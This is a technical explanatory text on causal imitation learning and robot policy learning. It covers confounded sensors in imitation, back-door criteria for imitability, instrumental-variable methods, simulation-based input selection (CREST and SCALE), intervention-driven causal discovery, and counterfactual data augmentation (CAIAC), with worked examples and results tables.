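| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| No compass, same mix of routes as the expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| No compass, always the expert's more frequent route | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Follows the compass | 68.8% | 39.6% |

In the original weather, following the compass costs only 6 percentage points, which a noisy test could easily miss.

Tagor and colleagues prove that giving some recorded situations more weight than others can't repair this policy. Following the needle is already the best fit for each reading taken separately, so it remains the best fit under any weighting. The argument would also apply to the simplest version of ALICE, which reweights recorded frames. It is consistent with Spencer and colleagues, who concede that cloning fails with hidden confounders even with unlimited data.

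### When copying the expert is enough

The general question is when an imitator with different sensors can do as well as the expert. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, answered it for a single decision. (Their paper dates from 2020, and the extension to several decisions from 2021.) They call the expert's performance imitable if the recordings determine a policy π that gives the same distribution of outcomes,

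P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model with the given causal graph. The recordings don't need to include the outcome. An imitable policy therefore comes with a guarantee that it does as well as the expert, but not with an estimate of how well that is.

Their criterion, the π-backdoor, requires a set Z of inputs available to the imitator that meets the ordinary back-door criterion. The right policy is then ordinary cloning from those inputs, π(x | z) = P(x | z). It works because

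P(y | do(π)) = Σ_{z,x} P(z) P(x | z) P(y | do(x), z) = Σ_{z,x} P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z) = P(y)

The middle step replaces do(x) with x, which the second rule of do-calculus permits for such a Z. Adding the compass to Z makes this step invalid. In the junction example, the step would then equate probabilities of 60% and 100%.

Zhang and colleagues also prove the converse. If no suitable Z exists, there is some model with the same graph in which no policy learned from the recordings can match the demonstrator's performance. They illustrate this with drone recordings of highway traffic, which show the positions and speeds of cars but not their tail lights. The tail light of the car ahead affects both how a driver reacts and whether that reaction is right. It is therefore a confounder, and because the imitator can't observe it, no observed variable blocks the path X ← tail light → Y. In the example's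 equations, the driver always succeeds, while an imitator succeeds half the time under any policy.

They then tested a traffic scene with a misleading input like the compass. The imitator could also observe whether a car on the left was braking, which depended on the unseen tail light and on unrecorded weather that affected the outcome. Cloning without this input almost exactly reproduced the expert's distribution of outcomes, with a total difference of 0.0018, compared with 0.2937 when the input was included.

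Imitating an expert and predicting the effect of an action are separate problems. When the outcome is missing from the recordings, the effect of an imitator's actions can't be calculated, but the imitator can sometimes still match the expert. In other cases the effect can be calculated, but the graph alone doesn't guarantee that any policy will match the expert. The recorded probabilities still allow a match in some of these cases, and Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that looks for one.

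### Several actions in a row

A walking robot acts hundreds of times before the outcome is known. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, show that the usual back-door criterion for chains of decisions is not enough for imitation. Their counterexample uses two hidden coin flips:

1. The expert's first action copies the first coin.
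2. A sensor then shows whether the two coins differ, and the expert's second action copies the sensor.
3. The run succeeds if the second action correctly indicates whether the first action and the second coin differ.

The expert always succeeds because its first action matches the first coin. The imitator can't observe that coin and has to guess its first action, so it succeeds half the time. The imitator's second action depends on the sensor, which carries information about the first coin. But the usual criterion checks the first action as if someone imposed the second from outside, so it misses the problem.

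The criterion that Kumor and colleagues propose, the sequential π-backdoor, includes the imitator's later behavior in the check. For each action Xᵢ, one chooses a set Zᵢ of inputs that are available before the action. One then redraws the graph, cutting all arrows into later actions and adding arrows from each later action's chosen inputs to that action. In the redrawn graph, at least one of these conditions must hold for every i:

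- Zᵢ blocks every path between Xᵢ and Y once the arrows out of Xᵢ are cut;
- no chain of arrows leads from Xᵢ to Y.

The latter condition covers mistakes that later actions make harmless. For example, an early guess may be unavoidable, but it is harmless if it can affect the outcome only through a later action that relies on a sensor the guess can't influence.

Cloning each action from its own set matches the expert when suitable sets exist. If none exist, no method can guarantee a match from the graph and recordings. The FINDOX algorithm finds the sets in polynomial time whenever they exist. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the criterion as the "imitation backdoor condition" and gives examples in which it holds but the usual sequential criterion does not, and examples of the reverse.

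The coin-flip example is a worst case, and the bias is often far smaller. Kumor and colleagues sampled 10,000 random models for each of four small graphs. On the three graphs that allow imitation, cloning from the inputs chosen by their criterion left an average gap to the expert of at most 0.05%. Where simpler rules chose the wrong inputs, such as all available ones, the average gap was only 0.13% to 0.27%. The criterion protects against bias in every model that fits the graph, including models that may seldom occur.

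### From one time step to a thousand

For the ant, the candidate inputs at one time step are its position, joint angles, velocities and compass reading. Including the compass opens a path from the wind to the expert's action that is otherwise blocked, so the chosen set contains every input except the compass.

Hiding the heading breaks the full condition for imitability. The heading influences both the expert's action and where the next step takes the robot, so it acts like the unseen tail light, and no available input blocks that path. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the remaining measurements carry enough information for a good approximation. The theorem therefore explains why the compass is a bad input but doesn't guarantee that the policy without it will match the expert.

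Applying the criterion to a whole episode is also slow. The graph has thousands of variables, and the list of inputs grows with every step. For 2,000 steps the calculation took 4.1 hours. Tagor and colleagues instead solve the problem exactly for a short stretch of k + 1 steps and reuse the answer as a sliding window, so that the policy always receives the chosen variables from the last k steps. This took a few seconds. They prove that the windowed inputs satisfy the criterion for the full episode if they do so for the short stretch and two assumptions hold:

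- Everything relevant to a variable lies at most k steps in its past. This includes its direct causes, any variables linked to it through a chain of hidden common causes, and the direct causes of those variables.
- The causal structure is the same at every time step.

The March 2026 version of the paper limited only how many steps a single arrow could span. The July version gives a counterexample showing that this limit is too weak. Even if every arrow spans one step, a path can run from the last action back to an action two steps earlier and then forward to the outcome. Blocking this path requires conditioning on the earlier action, which a one-step window leaves out.

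Simulated physics suits these assumptions because the next state depends only on the current state and the forces acting on it. Slowly changing friction or a persistent hidden goal would violate the limit on influence. The researchers used windows of 10 steps for the ant and 2 for a humanoid robot. On the large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best, while windows of 0 and 100 steps made most methods worse.

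### Four learning algorithms with and without the misleading sensor

The humanoid had to cross similar mazes during earth tremors. It couldn't observe the velocity of its center of mass and instead received a ground-vibration reading, which the tremors distorted. It had 21 controllable joints and up to 2,000 steps per attempt, compared with 8 joints and 1,000 steps for the ant.

The researchers trained four algorithms on each task, once with all sensors and once with the adjusted inputs, which leave out the compass or vibration sensor. Two of the algorithms were behavior cloning and GAIL. The others, SQIL and IQ-Learn, learn from stored experience that includes both the expert's steps and their own. SQIL gives each expert step a reward of 1 and each of its own steps a reward of 0. It then trains a network Q to estimate the future reward of taking action x with inputs z, by moving Q(z, x)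 toward

r + γ [Q(z′, x′) − α log π(x′ | z′)]

Here r is the reward, z′ is the next inputs, and x′ is the action the policy would take there. The discount γ is 0.99, and the term with α rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. In practice, Q on the right is replaced by the lower of two networks' estimates. Repeating this update passes reward backward through the episode, so a step that leads the robot back to the expert's route earns credit even if the expert never took that step.

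IQ-Learn looks for a Q without assigning rewards. The reward implied by Q is Q(z, x) − γV(z′), where V(z′) is the value of the next inputs, and it should be high on the expert's steps without being large elsewhere. Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn are SQIL and IQ-Learn with the adjusted inputs as z.

Each cell below gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal, with adjusted inputs before the slash and all sensors after it:

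| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 77.9 / 0 | 74.1 / 0 | 90.7 / 0 | 84.3 / 0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 39.8 / 0 | 7.3 / 0 | 45.0 / 0 | 58.9 / 0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 10.4 / 5.4 | 0 / 0 | 24.7 / 0.1 | 19.1 / 2.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 / 5.0 | 0 / 0 | 8.0 / 0 | 3.0 / 0 |

On the ant mazes, removing one sensor changed the result from no success to frequent success. Before the wind changed, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn had earned similar rewards with and without the compass, and sometimes slightly higher rewards with it. Testing in the recorded conditions would therefore not have revealed the fault. Similarly, in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, selecting by validation loss favored the worse Pong player.

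Adjustment didn't prevent errors from compounding. Adjusted cloning kept 89% of the expert's success rate on the medium ant maze, 71% on the large one and 31% on the medium humanoid maze. On the large ant maze it followed the expert's route at first, then drifted into places that the recordings didn't cover. GAIL had to find the whole route by trial and error before it could learn from the later parts, and it seldom did so in the larger mazes.

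The large humanoid maze results provide little evidence about adjustment. No method had a success rate above 8%, and the expert reached only 7%. Each imitator made only 100 test attempts there, so cloning's apparent gain is an increase from 5 successes to 8. Tagor and colleagues suggest that SQIL and IQ-Learn depend more on a good expert than cloning does.

In all these tests, a robot succeeds if it reaches the goal in time, and the reward includes a penalty for each step before it gets there. The researchers describe robots steering into walls and stumbling, but they did not count collisions or falls.

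### Weak distortion, and a sensor built to mislead

The researchers also varied how strongly the wind distorted the compass, from 15% to the full amount used in the main tests. On the medium ant maze, the success rates (again with adjusted inputs before the slash) were:

| Distortion | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 80.6 / 47.7 | 76.6 / 80.5 | 86.5 / 80.2 | 82.5 / 80.7 |
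| 50% | 81.1 / 30.6 | 83.4 / 40.0 | 87.8 / 0 | 83.4 / 0 |
| 85% | 81.6 / 0 | 79.5 / 38.4 | 82.6 / 0 | 84.6 / 0 |
| 100% | 77.9 / 0 | 74.1 / 0 | 90.7 / 0 | 84.3 / 0 |

At 15% distortion, the compass was still a fairly good guide to the heading, and GAIL did better with it than without it. IQ-Learn lost less than 2 percentage points by using it. On the large maze, however, the best result with the compass was 21.2%, compared with 51.8% for adjusted SQIL. Small errors in heading probably add up over the longer route.

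The table also shows roughly how much results vary by chance. The adjusted imitators never use the compass, so their task is the same in all four rows, yet GAIL's success rate ranges from 74.1% to 83.4% and SQIL's from 82.6% to 90.7%. GAIL's advantage of 3.9 points with the compass is well below either spread. The researchers trained with three random seeds, but their standard errors are about what 1,000 test attempts alone would produce, so the errors seem to leave out differences between training runs. The drop from about 80% to zero is far too large to be chance, but the ranking of the adjusted algorithms is less certain.

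It is harder to say how much of that collapse is due to confounding. The distortion setting changes only the compass, not the wind's force on the robot. A policy that relies on a compass will fail when the compass becomes unreliable, even if the wind has no other effect. The open path explains why using the compass can be harmful even when conditions stay the same, but that harm was too small to notice in training. Most of the damage came from the change in what a given compass reading meant.

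An engineer might have found the fault without a causal graph by removing one sensor at a time and testing the robot in different winds. The experiment didn't test this approach, or methods that hide inputs at random or search for the best subset. It compared using all the sensors with leaving out one that the researchers had designed to mislead. The researchers also supplied the causal graph, which was correct because they had built the simulation from it. They acknowledge that an arrow missing from the graph could lead to the wrong choice of inputs and a biased policy. On a physical robot, someone would have to know that wind disturbs the compass before the criterion could exclude it, and anyone who knew that might distrust the compass anyway. The criterion should be more useful when many sensors and hidden causes interact and it is less obvious which sensors to exclude, but the maze experiments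 didn't test such a case.

### Using older states instead of a causal graph

Instrumental variables can handle some hidden confounders without the whole causal graph. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* explains the idea with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so sales records can make it look as though higher prices attract customers. Fuel cost can serve as the instrument because it changes ticket prices but does not otherwise affect demand. Comparing sales when fuel is expensive and when it is cheap therefore reveals the effect of price. An instrument must be related to the supposed cause, affect the result only through that cause, and be independent of the hidden confounder.

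In imitation learning, the supposed cause is the robot's current state and the effect is the expert's action. For example, a hypothetical pilot is trying to fly a drone along a line. When the drone is s meters to the right of the line, the pilot intends a correction of −0.5s meters, which takes effect by the next time step. The pilot's hand also twitches at random, and each twitch adds the same amount to two successive commands. A twitch to the right therefore moves the drone right and pushes the next command to the right. This makes the corrections in the recordings look weaker than the pilot intended, so a cloned policy learns −0.25s.

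The drone's position one step earlier can serve as an instrument. It influences the current position but precedes both of the twitches that affect the current command. If the twitches are independent with variance 1, the earlier position has a covariance of −1.5 with the current command and 3 with the current position. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives the intended −0.5.

If each twitch lasts for three commands, the same calculation gives −0.34, because the same twitch now affects both the earlier position and the current command. Using the position two steps back gives −0.5 again. A method that assumes the wrong duration is therefore still biased. A 2022 method by Swamy and colleagues always uses the state one step back, which is correct only if the disturbance affects no more than two successive actions. Shao and colleagues use older parts of the trajectory as instruments,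 but their method requires the duration to be known.

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to find the right delay from the recordings:

1. Take an older state as a candidate instrument.
2. Use it to estimate the expert's policy, and subtract the estimated action from the recorded one.
3. Test whether what remains is statistically independent of the candidate. If so, accept it, and otherwise try another state.

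The method then uses a simulator to generate current states from the accepted older state, so that the generated states don't contain the recorded disturbances. It fits the expert's recorded actions to these states. Another version uses only recordings.

This approach relies on assumptions about the disturbance instead of a known graph. The disturbance must add to the expert's action, last for a limited number of steps, and work the same way throughout. In a linear system, at least some of the noise must also be non-normal. If all of it is normally distributed, every candidate passes the test, valid or not, and the method could not find the right delay for the drone. Nonlinear systems have a different condition, which is hard to check because it involves the expert's unknown policy.

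The method also addresses a different fault from the one in the mazes. It removes unwanted noise from the expert's actions once someone has chosen the robot's inputs, so the ant's designers could not use it to decide whether to include a compass.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated walking robots, with disturbances lasting 3 to 7 steps. Given enough recordings, it picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time for every type of noise they tried. The resulting policies predicted the expert's actions better and earned more reward than policies from ordinary cloning or methods with a fixed delay. However, they also did better when there was no confounding, so at least part of their advantage must come from something other than removing confounding bias. The tests measured prediction error and reward, but not crashes or falls.

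## Choosing a controller's inputs by experiments in simulation: CREST and SCALE

In the wind and tremor experiments, the researchers had to supply the causal graph that ruled out the compass. If a simulator of the task exists, a robot can find out by experiment which inputs matter. Carrying out do(X = x) in a simulator means resetting the scene, setting X to x, leaving everything else alone and running the task again. A simulator can restart the same scene any number of times, and a failed run breaks nothing, whereas a real trip down the hospital corridor can't be rerun with a dry floor.

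*Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning of Robot Manipulation* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced CREST, a method that uses experiments in simulation to choose the inputs of policies for robot arms. CREST's successor, SCALE, finds several skills for one task, each with its own inputs.

### Interventions on a simulated scene

Tabitha Lee's thesis *Causal Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2024) describes the simulator as a structural causal model that sets up the scene, followed by a physics engine that computes what happens when the robot acts. For example, a block of height h rests on a table of height 0.4, so its center is at h/2 + 0.4. The intervention do(h = 0.6) moves the center to 0.7 because the center depends on h, while the table and the block's horizontal position don't change. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) makes such interventions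 easy by letting a person or the learning program set any of the causal variables, such as the masses, colors and sizes of blocks.

The thesis gives the example of a home robot that puts fitness weights back on a rack. One manufacturer colors its weights by mass, so a policy could learn to choose its settings by color and then fail with another manufacturer's weights. Repainting a weight in the simulator doesn't affect how the robot should lift it, but changing its mass does.

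### How CREST tests a variable

The policies in these experiments have two levels. At the start of a task, an upper policy receives a list of numbers describing the scene and chooses a few settings, such as how far to lift a block. A fixed controller then carries out the motion with those settings. CREST decides which scene variables the upper policy receives:

1. Draw a random scene and search for settings that solve it. They need to work only in this scene.
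2. Change one variable and run the task again with the same settings.
3. If the task now fails, mark the variable as relevant. If it succeeds, leave the variable out.
4. For each relevant variable, solve the changed scene too, and look for a solution that alters as few settings as possible. The variable becomes an input only for the settings that had to change.

As an invented example, a robot has to shove a box so that it stops at a line. The settings are the strength and direction of the shove. Four scene variables can change, and the shove works if its strength is within 10% of 5 units per kilogram. In the first scene the box weighs 2 kg, and a strength of 10 solves the task. The robot repeats that shove after each change:

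| Variable changed | From | To | Strength needed | Result of the old shove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass of the box | 2 kg | 3 kg | 15 | Stops short |
| Color of the box | Red | Blue | 10 | Reaches the line |
| Mug beside the path | 20 cm away | 40 cm away | 10 | Reaches the line |
| Brightness of the lamp | 60% | 20% | 10 | Reaches the line |

Only mass is relevant. In step 4, the search might solve the 3 kg scene with a strength of 15 and a direction that differs from the old one by one degree. If restoring the old direction still solves the task, mass becomes an input only for strength.

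Testing only one new value can mislead, because at 2.1 kg the box needs a strength of 10.5, and the old shove is close enough that mass would look irrelevant. If the new mass is drawn uniformly from 1 to 3 kg, a single test misses the effect of mass 20% of the time. The procedure in Lee's thesis therefore tries several random values of each variable and uses a statistical test to decide whether the reward changes often enough. With five values, the chance that all of them miss the effect of mass is about 0.03%.

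De Haan and colleagues began their search for the right inputs with an expert's recordings. Without an expert, CREST holds the action fixed and checks whether changing an input changes the outcome.

### Training and transfer

Lee and colleagues built three kinds of network. The baseline received every scene variable, the reduced network received only the relevant ones, and the partitioned network had a small separate part for each setting that received only that setting's inputs. They trained each network in a fast, simplified simulator on scenes with randomly varied inputs, then moved it to a more realistic simulator and continued training if necessary.

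The first task was to stack one block on another among ten blocks. Seven numbers describe each block, which makes 70 variables. CREST correctly picked five of them, namely the horizontal positions of the two blocks (two numbers each) and the height of the lower one. To test the policies under distribution shift, Lee and colleagues used half of all possible colors in the first simulator and the other half in the second. They repeated the whole process ten times:

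| | All 70 variables | Reduced, 5 variables | Partitioned, 5 variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated runs for initial training | 121,600 | 70,500 | 71,300 |
| Policies that needed no more training, same colors | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Policies that needed no more training, new colors | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average further runs needed, new colors | 8,900 | 500 | 100 |

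This is strong evidence that irrelevant inputs can harm a controller's performance, though the fault differs from the brake-light confusion because color doesn't seem to have predicted the right settings even in training. The baseline had learned to ignore color only within the training range, and its output for other colors was arbitrary. A network without color inputs can't fail in this way.

On a real Franka Panda arm, each kind of policy made ten attempts with no further training. The baseline brought the block to within about half a block's width of its goal 3 times, the reduced network 9 times and the partitioned network 10 times. But the block ended up stacked only 1, 4 and 6 times, respectively. A policy calculated from the known geometry stacked it every time, so the camera and the arm's control system were not enough to explain the failures. (The researchers typed in the block heights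 because the camera could not measure them accurately.)

The second task was to open a hinged crate, and 6 of its 80 variables were relevant. For this task, the fast simulator modeled geometry but not forces, so no policy worked in the realistic simulator without further training. After the colors changed, the baseline needed about 55% more of this training, while the reduced network needed almost no extra. With the stiffest crate, the baseline took an average of 27.3 rounds of further training and the reduced network 16.4. The partitioned network did worse than the baseline on the two less stiff crates, which suggests that assigning inputs to separate settings can impose a structure that doesn't suit the more realistic physics.

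These tests measured success and training time. In the fast simulator, the crate reward included a penalty meant to encourage safe, low-force motions. The researchers set this penalty to zero in the realistic simulator, so the results don't show whether fewer inputs made the arm's motions gentler.

### SCALE: different inputs in different regions

If the mug in the shoving example can also stand in the box's path, its position matters in some scenes and not in others. CREST's answer then depends on the scene it starts from. SCALE, which Lee, Shivam Vats and colleagues presented in 2023, uses those differences to divide a task into skills:

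1. Solve several hundred random scenes.
2. In each solved scene, run CREST with small changes, covering perhaps 10% of each variable's range, to find what the policy needs there. Run it again with changes over the full range to find which variables determine where that kind of solution applies.
3. Group the scenes in which the same variables matter to the policy, and discard rare groups.
4. For each group, learn the region of scenes it covers and fit a small policy with only the relevant inputs.
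5. Try each skill on new scenes and train a classifier to predict where it will succeed. In use, the robot picks the skill with the highest predicted chance of success.

The thesis illustrates this with a block that the robot must carry over an obstacle and place on a target block. If the obstacle is shorter than the target, a small change in the obstacle's height makes no difference, so the first skill needs only the target's height. A large change can make the obstacle taller than the target, and then the old motion fails. The obstacle's height therefore helps define the skill's region without being an input to its policy. A second skill, for tall obstacles, needs both heights. Each skill alone solved a little over half of 320 test scenes, and together they solved all 320. A single linear policy solved 62% to 64%. The comparison favors SCALE because the correct lifting height follows a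 different straight line on each side of the boundary, which a nonlinear policy could fit but a single linear one can't.

The main simulated tests used two tasks. The first was block stacking with 36 variables, of which the skills used four to six. In the second, the arm had to push a peg 1 cm wide into a hole 1.3 cm wide, whose measured position was typically off by 3 mm. Pushing straight down worked only 34% of the time, so the robot had to find its position by touching one of four nearby walls. Eight variables gave the positions of the walls, and each useful skill needed only one of them.

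| Task and type of policy | SCALE | One policy, inputs from CREST | One policy, all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking, linear | 90.5% | 89.9% | 86.0% |
| Stacking, neural network | 63.4% | 60.8% | 10.1% |
| Peg, linear | 96.5% | 62.9% | 62.5% |
| Peg, neural network | 88.7% | 55.5% | 12.9% |

In stacking, using separate skills added little to CREST's input selection. Selecting inputs greatly helped the neural network, which had fewer than 600 training examples, but helped linear policies much less. With another standard method of fitting the linear policies, the one with all 36 inputs reached 90.2%, compared with 90.9% for SCALE.

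The large gain on the peg task seems to come from sorting the training examples, and probably not from switching between skills. One of the linear skills solved 98.4% of the scenes by itself, slightly more than the full set of skills did. The unsorted data mix motions that press against different walls, and a policy fitted to all of them can end up with a compromise that suits none of them.

When the researchers more than doubled the range of wall positions, the success rate fell to 64.8% for SCALE, 44.9% for the single policy with all inputs and 39.8% for the single policy with CREST's input. SCALE had an advantage in this test because the researchers retrained its success classifiers on the new range.

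On the real arm, linear SCALE stacked the block in 9 of 10 attempts, the same as a single policy with CREST's inputs. The linear policy with all inputs succeeded in 5. It tended to lift the block too low and knock the target block out of place, which was recorded only as a failure to stack. SCALE chose the same skill every time, so this test supports the choice of inputs but not the use of several skills.

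SCALE's skills did transfer better to a harder task. In simulation, with a planner supplying the height of the growing stack, linear SCALE built five-block towers in 48.3% of attempts without retraining, while no single learned policy exceeded 1.3%.

### An agent that has to arrange its own experiments

CREST can set any variable directly, but a real robot can change things only through its own actions, and it may need a long series of them to reach an informative situation. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, studied this problem in a small grid world called KeyChest. The agent loses health at every step and regains it by eating food. It also collects keys, which it uses up to open chests for a reward.

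In two of the three layouts, the agent usually has a key by the time it eats. The food sensor also gives false readings, so "food here, and at least one key" predicts a gain in health better than "food here" does. A model trained on ordinary play therefore wrongly includes an arrow from keys to health. To reveal this error, the agent has to spend its keys on chests and then eat.

The method first fits a linear model that predicts the next values of all the variables from the current ones. It then trains the agent on a special reward for producing data that could contradict the model, adds the new data and refits. Volodin and colleagues compared three such rewards:

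- **Edge.** To test an arrow from i to j that the model takes to be positive, the reward is fᵢ − fⱼ, where f is a variable's value. It is highest when the supposed cause is high and the supposed effect is low.
- **Node.** The reward is −|fᵢ − x| − d, which pays the agent for bringing variable i to the value x. The penalty d grows as the other variables depart from their earlier averages and variances. Another version replaces d with a share of the previous reward.
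- **Loss.** The reward is the model's squared prediction error, so the agent looks for any situation that the model predicts badly.

The aim is a graph that holds up under the most unfavorable behavior:

G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G)

Here L_π(G) is the prediction error of graph G on data collected by policy π. A graph that relies on keys has low error on data from ordinary play but high error on data from a policy that eats without keys.

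In the layouts with the false link, random play and training on the game's own reward almost never led to the right graph. Training on the special rewards led to it more often. The loss reward worked best on the smaller of these layouts because the other two rewards depend on picking the right arrow or variable to test. On the third layout, which changed at random between episodes, random play was enough to find the right graph.

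Volodin and colleagues also prove that random play suffices if some graph predicts everything perfectly and data is unlimited. The guarantee no longer holds with noise, and even without noise, collecting enough data may take impractically long. If reaching an informative situation requires 20 correct choices in a row between two moves, random play reaches it about once in a million attempts.

The study measured whether the graph was correct, not how well the agent played. People also designed the variables by hand, including combinations such as food with keys. On a physical robot, the rewards could be dangerous. In the test of the false arrow, the agent gets the edge reward for holding keys while its health is low, and it dies if its health reaches zero. CREST avoids this danger because its failures happen in simulation, but its results then depend on the simulator.

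### What the simulator leaves out

A variable that CREST rejects in simulation may still matter in the real world. Lee and colleagues assume that the simulator includes every variable that will differ when the robot is used and that it approximates the task well enough. They argue that this is easier than simulating the physics exactly. For example, an engineer may know that a heavier object needs a harder push without being able to model friction precisely. After the transfer, they retrain the whole network, which can correct how it uses its inputs but can't restore one that CREST removed.

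Keeping a useless variable is therefore a less serious mistake than dropping a useful one. In tests on artificial problems with 8 or 20 variables, CREST found all the relevant variables in every trial, though random noise in the actions also made it keep some irrelevant ones. The problems were designed to meet CREST's assumptions.

The peg task shows that this method can miss a relevant variable even when the simulator is right. One of SCALE's five skills had no inputs, although it clearly used the walls. According to the thesis, the peg was touching two walls, and when the simulator moved either one, the other still guided the peg. Changing one variable at a time can't detect a cause when another variable can produce the same effect. The skill solved about 65% of scenes, and the success classifiers kept the robot from choosing it.

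A variable that has no effect under intervention can still carry useful information. Suppose red boxes have a rubber coating that makes them harder to push, and the simulator doesn't include coatings. Repainting a box wouldn't change how hard the robot has to push it, in the simulator or in reality. But a robot that can't sense the coating can only infer it from the color, which CREST would discard. The fitness-weight example avoids this problem by assuming that the robot knows each weight's mass.

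For future work, the thesis suggests learning the simulator's causal model from data, and using other methods to find suitable variables when people can't list them. The real-arm trials did not deliberately include a variable that mattered on the arm but not in the simulator, so they don't show how often such a mismatch would cause a failure.

### Randomizing every variable instead

Domain randomization breaks the links between variables, just as a coin flip that sets the hospital robot's speed does, so color no longer predicts mass. The network keeps all its inputs and has to learn which ones to ignore. The baseline in the CREST experiments was trained this way, so the experiments provide a direct comparison.

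In block stacking, randomizing everything took about 51,000 more training runs than randomizing only the five relevant variables. That figure excludes the runs needed to find those five, a number Lee and colleagues don't report. If each of the 70 variables took 20 reruns, testing them all from one starting scene would take 1,400 runs, plus the search for a solution, so CREST probably saves computation overall. SCALE, however, ran CREST twice in each of 585 stacking scenes with 36 variables, which would take more than 840,000 runs at 20 reruns per test.

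The benefit of selection also depends on how far conditions change. With the same colors in both simulators, the fully randomized policy needed only about 800 further runs on average. It did badly with new colors because its training had left out half of them, and wider randomization would have covered most of that gap. In Chen and colleagues' test with distracting cubes, the best randomized training did better than their mask search. CREST has the clearest advantage when a variable is irrelevant but nobody can predict its values. If the variable does matter, a randomized policy still receives it and can learn to use it through further training on the real robot.

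CREST, like de Haan and colleagues' search, needs inputs that are already separate variables, so Lee's thesis uses randomization directly for tasks that start from images. One network trained on about 100,000 rendered scenes with random camera positions, lighting, textures and clutter to recognize how doors, drawers and similar parts move. It then worked on real photographs without further training.

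## Training on altered scenes: counterfactual data for robots that learn from fixed records

CREST can find out whether a mug matters by moving it in a simulator and running the task again. A robot that has only recordings can't do this, and the recordings may never show the mug anywhere else. Dai and colleagues describe a coffee-making lesson in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. Suppose the bowl is always exactly 10 centimeters to the right of the cup, and the policy has to output where the hand should go. With positions in centimeters along the table, every policy of the form

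hand = w × cup + (1 − w) × (bowl − 10)

fits the recordings perfectly, whatever the value of w. If someone then moves the bowl 20 centimeters further right, the hand misses the cup by 20(1 − w) centimeters. Only w = 1 is safe, and more recordings of the same arrangement would not favor it.

One remedy is to create the missing recordings by changing the bowl's position in real ones. These counterfactual recordings are easy to construct when the robot's action did not affect the bowl, so the method has to work out which objects each action affected.

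### Measuring what an action affects

Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, propose a method called CAIAC for robots that handle several objects. It assumes that the recorded state already consists of separate entities, such as a gripper, a cup and a bowl. For each entity j in a recorded state s, it computes the causal action influence, a measure that Seitzer and colleagues introduced in 2021:

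Cʲ(s) = I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s) = E_a[ D_KL( P(S′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ P(S′ⱼ | s) ) ]

S′ⱼ is the entity's next state and A is the action. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that state. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. If the bowl's next state has the same distribution whatever the robot does, its influence score is zero.

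The computer estimates the score as follows:

1. Train a neural network on the recordings to predict each entity's next state from the current state and action, as a normal distribution with a mean and a variance.
2. For a recorded state, draw 64 random actions from the whole range available to the robot, and predict the result of each.
3. Average the 64 predicted distributions to get P(S′ⱼ | s).
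4. Compute how far each prediction diverges from that average, and take the mean.
5. If the mean is no higher than a fixed threshold, classify the entity as unaffected.

For example, a gripper touches a cup, and a bowl stands 10 centimeters beyond it. The robot either pushes or waits, with equal probability, and the only outcome considered is whether each object moves. The cup moves 90% of the time after a push and 10% of the time after waiting, so it moves 50% of the time if the action is unknown. Both divergences equal 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, so the cup scores 0.37. The bowl stays still either way and scores zero. With a threshold of 0.05, which Armengol Urpí and colleagues used for a block-pushing task, the action counts as affecting the cup but not the bowl.

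### Swapping the unaffected objects

CAIAC keeps the action and everything it affects. For each unaffected entity, it draws another recorded moment at random. If the entity was unaffected then too, CAIAC copies its states before and after that moment into the first recording. In the example, with positions in centimeters:

| | Action | Gripper | Cup | Bowl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded moment | Push right | 10 → 13 | 12 → 15 | 22 → 22 |
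| Another recorded moment | Move left | 70 → 67 | 50 → 50 | 60 → 60 |
| Altered moment | Push right | 10 → 13 | 12 → 15 | 60 → 60 |

The bowl is now 48 centimeters from the cup, so a policy that uses the bowl to locate the cup no longer fits the data. Copying both states also preserves the object's own motion, for example on a conveyor belt. If the policy learns from multi-step sequences, the object must be unaffected at every step.

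A swap can use only object states that appear somewhere in the recordings. If every recording shows a cabinet open, CAIAC can't produce a closed one.

### How a swap can produce an impossible scene

CAIAC assumes that objects rarely influence one another except through the robot. Its causal graph has arrows from each entity to its own next state and from the action to some entities, but none between objects. Armengol Urpí and colleagues consider this assumption realistic for their kitchen tasks and for factories where parts interact only under a robot's control.

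The assumption fails if the bowl stands on a tray. Pushing the cup affects neither of them, so CAIAC may take the tray's position from one recording and the bowl's from another. The altered recording then shows the bowl staying in midair.

Objects that are independent in both source recordings can also collide in the combined scene. If the copied bowl position had been 14, the cup would have passed through a bowl that didn't move. Recomputing the influence scores might catch this, but the network would then have to score a scene unlike those it trained on. Armengol Urpí and colleagues skip the check and accept a small fraction of impossible examples. To see how common these were, they reset a kitchen simulator to the altered starting states and replayed the recorded actions. The results mostly agreed with CAIAC's altered recordings, but the remaining errors could matter for safety, since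 an example like the cup and bowl teaches the robot that a collision has no consequences.

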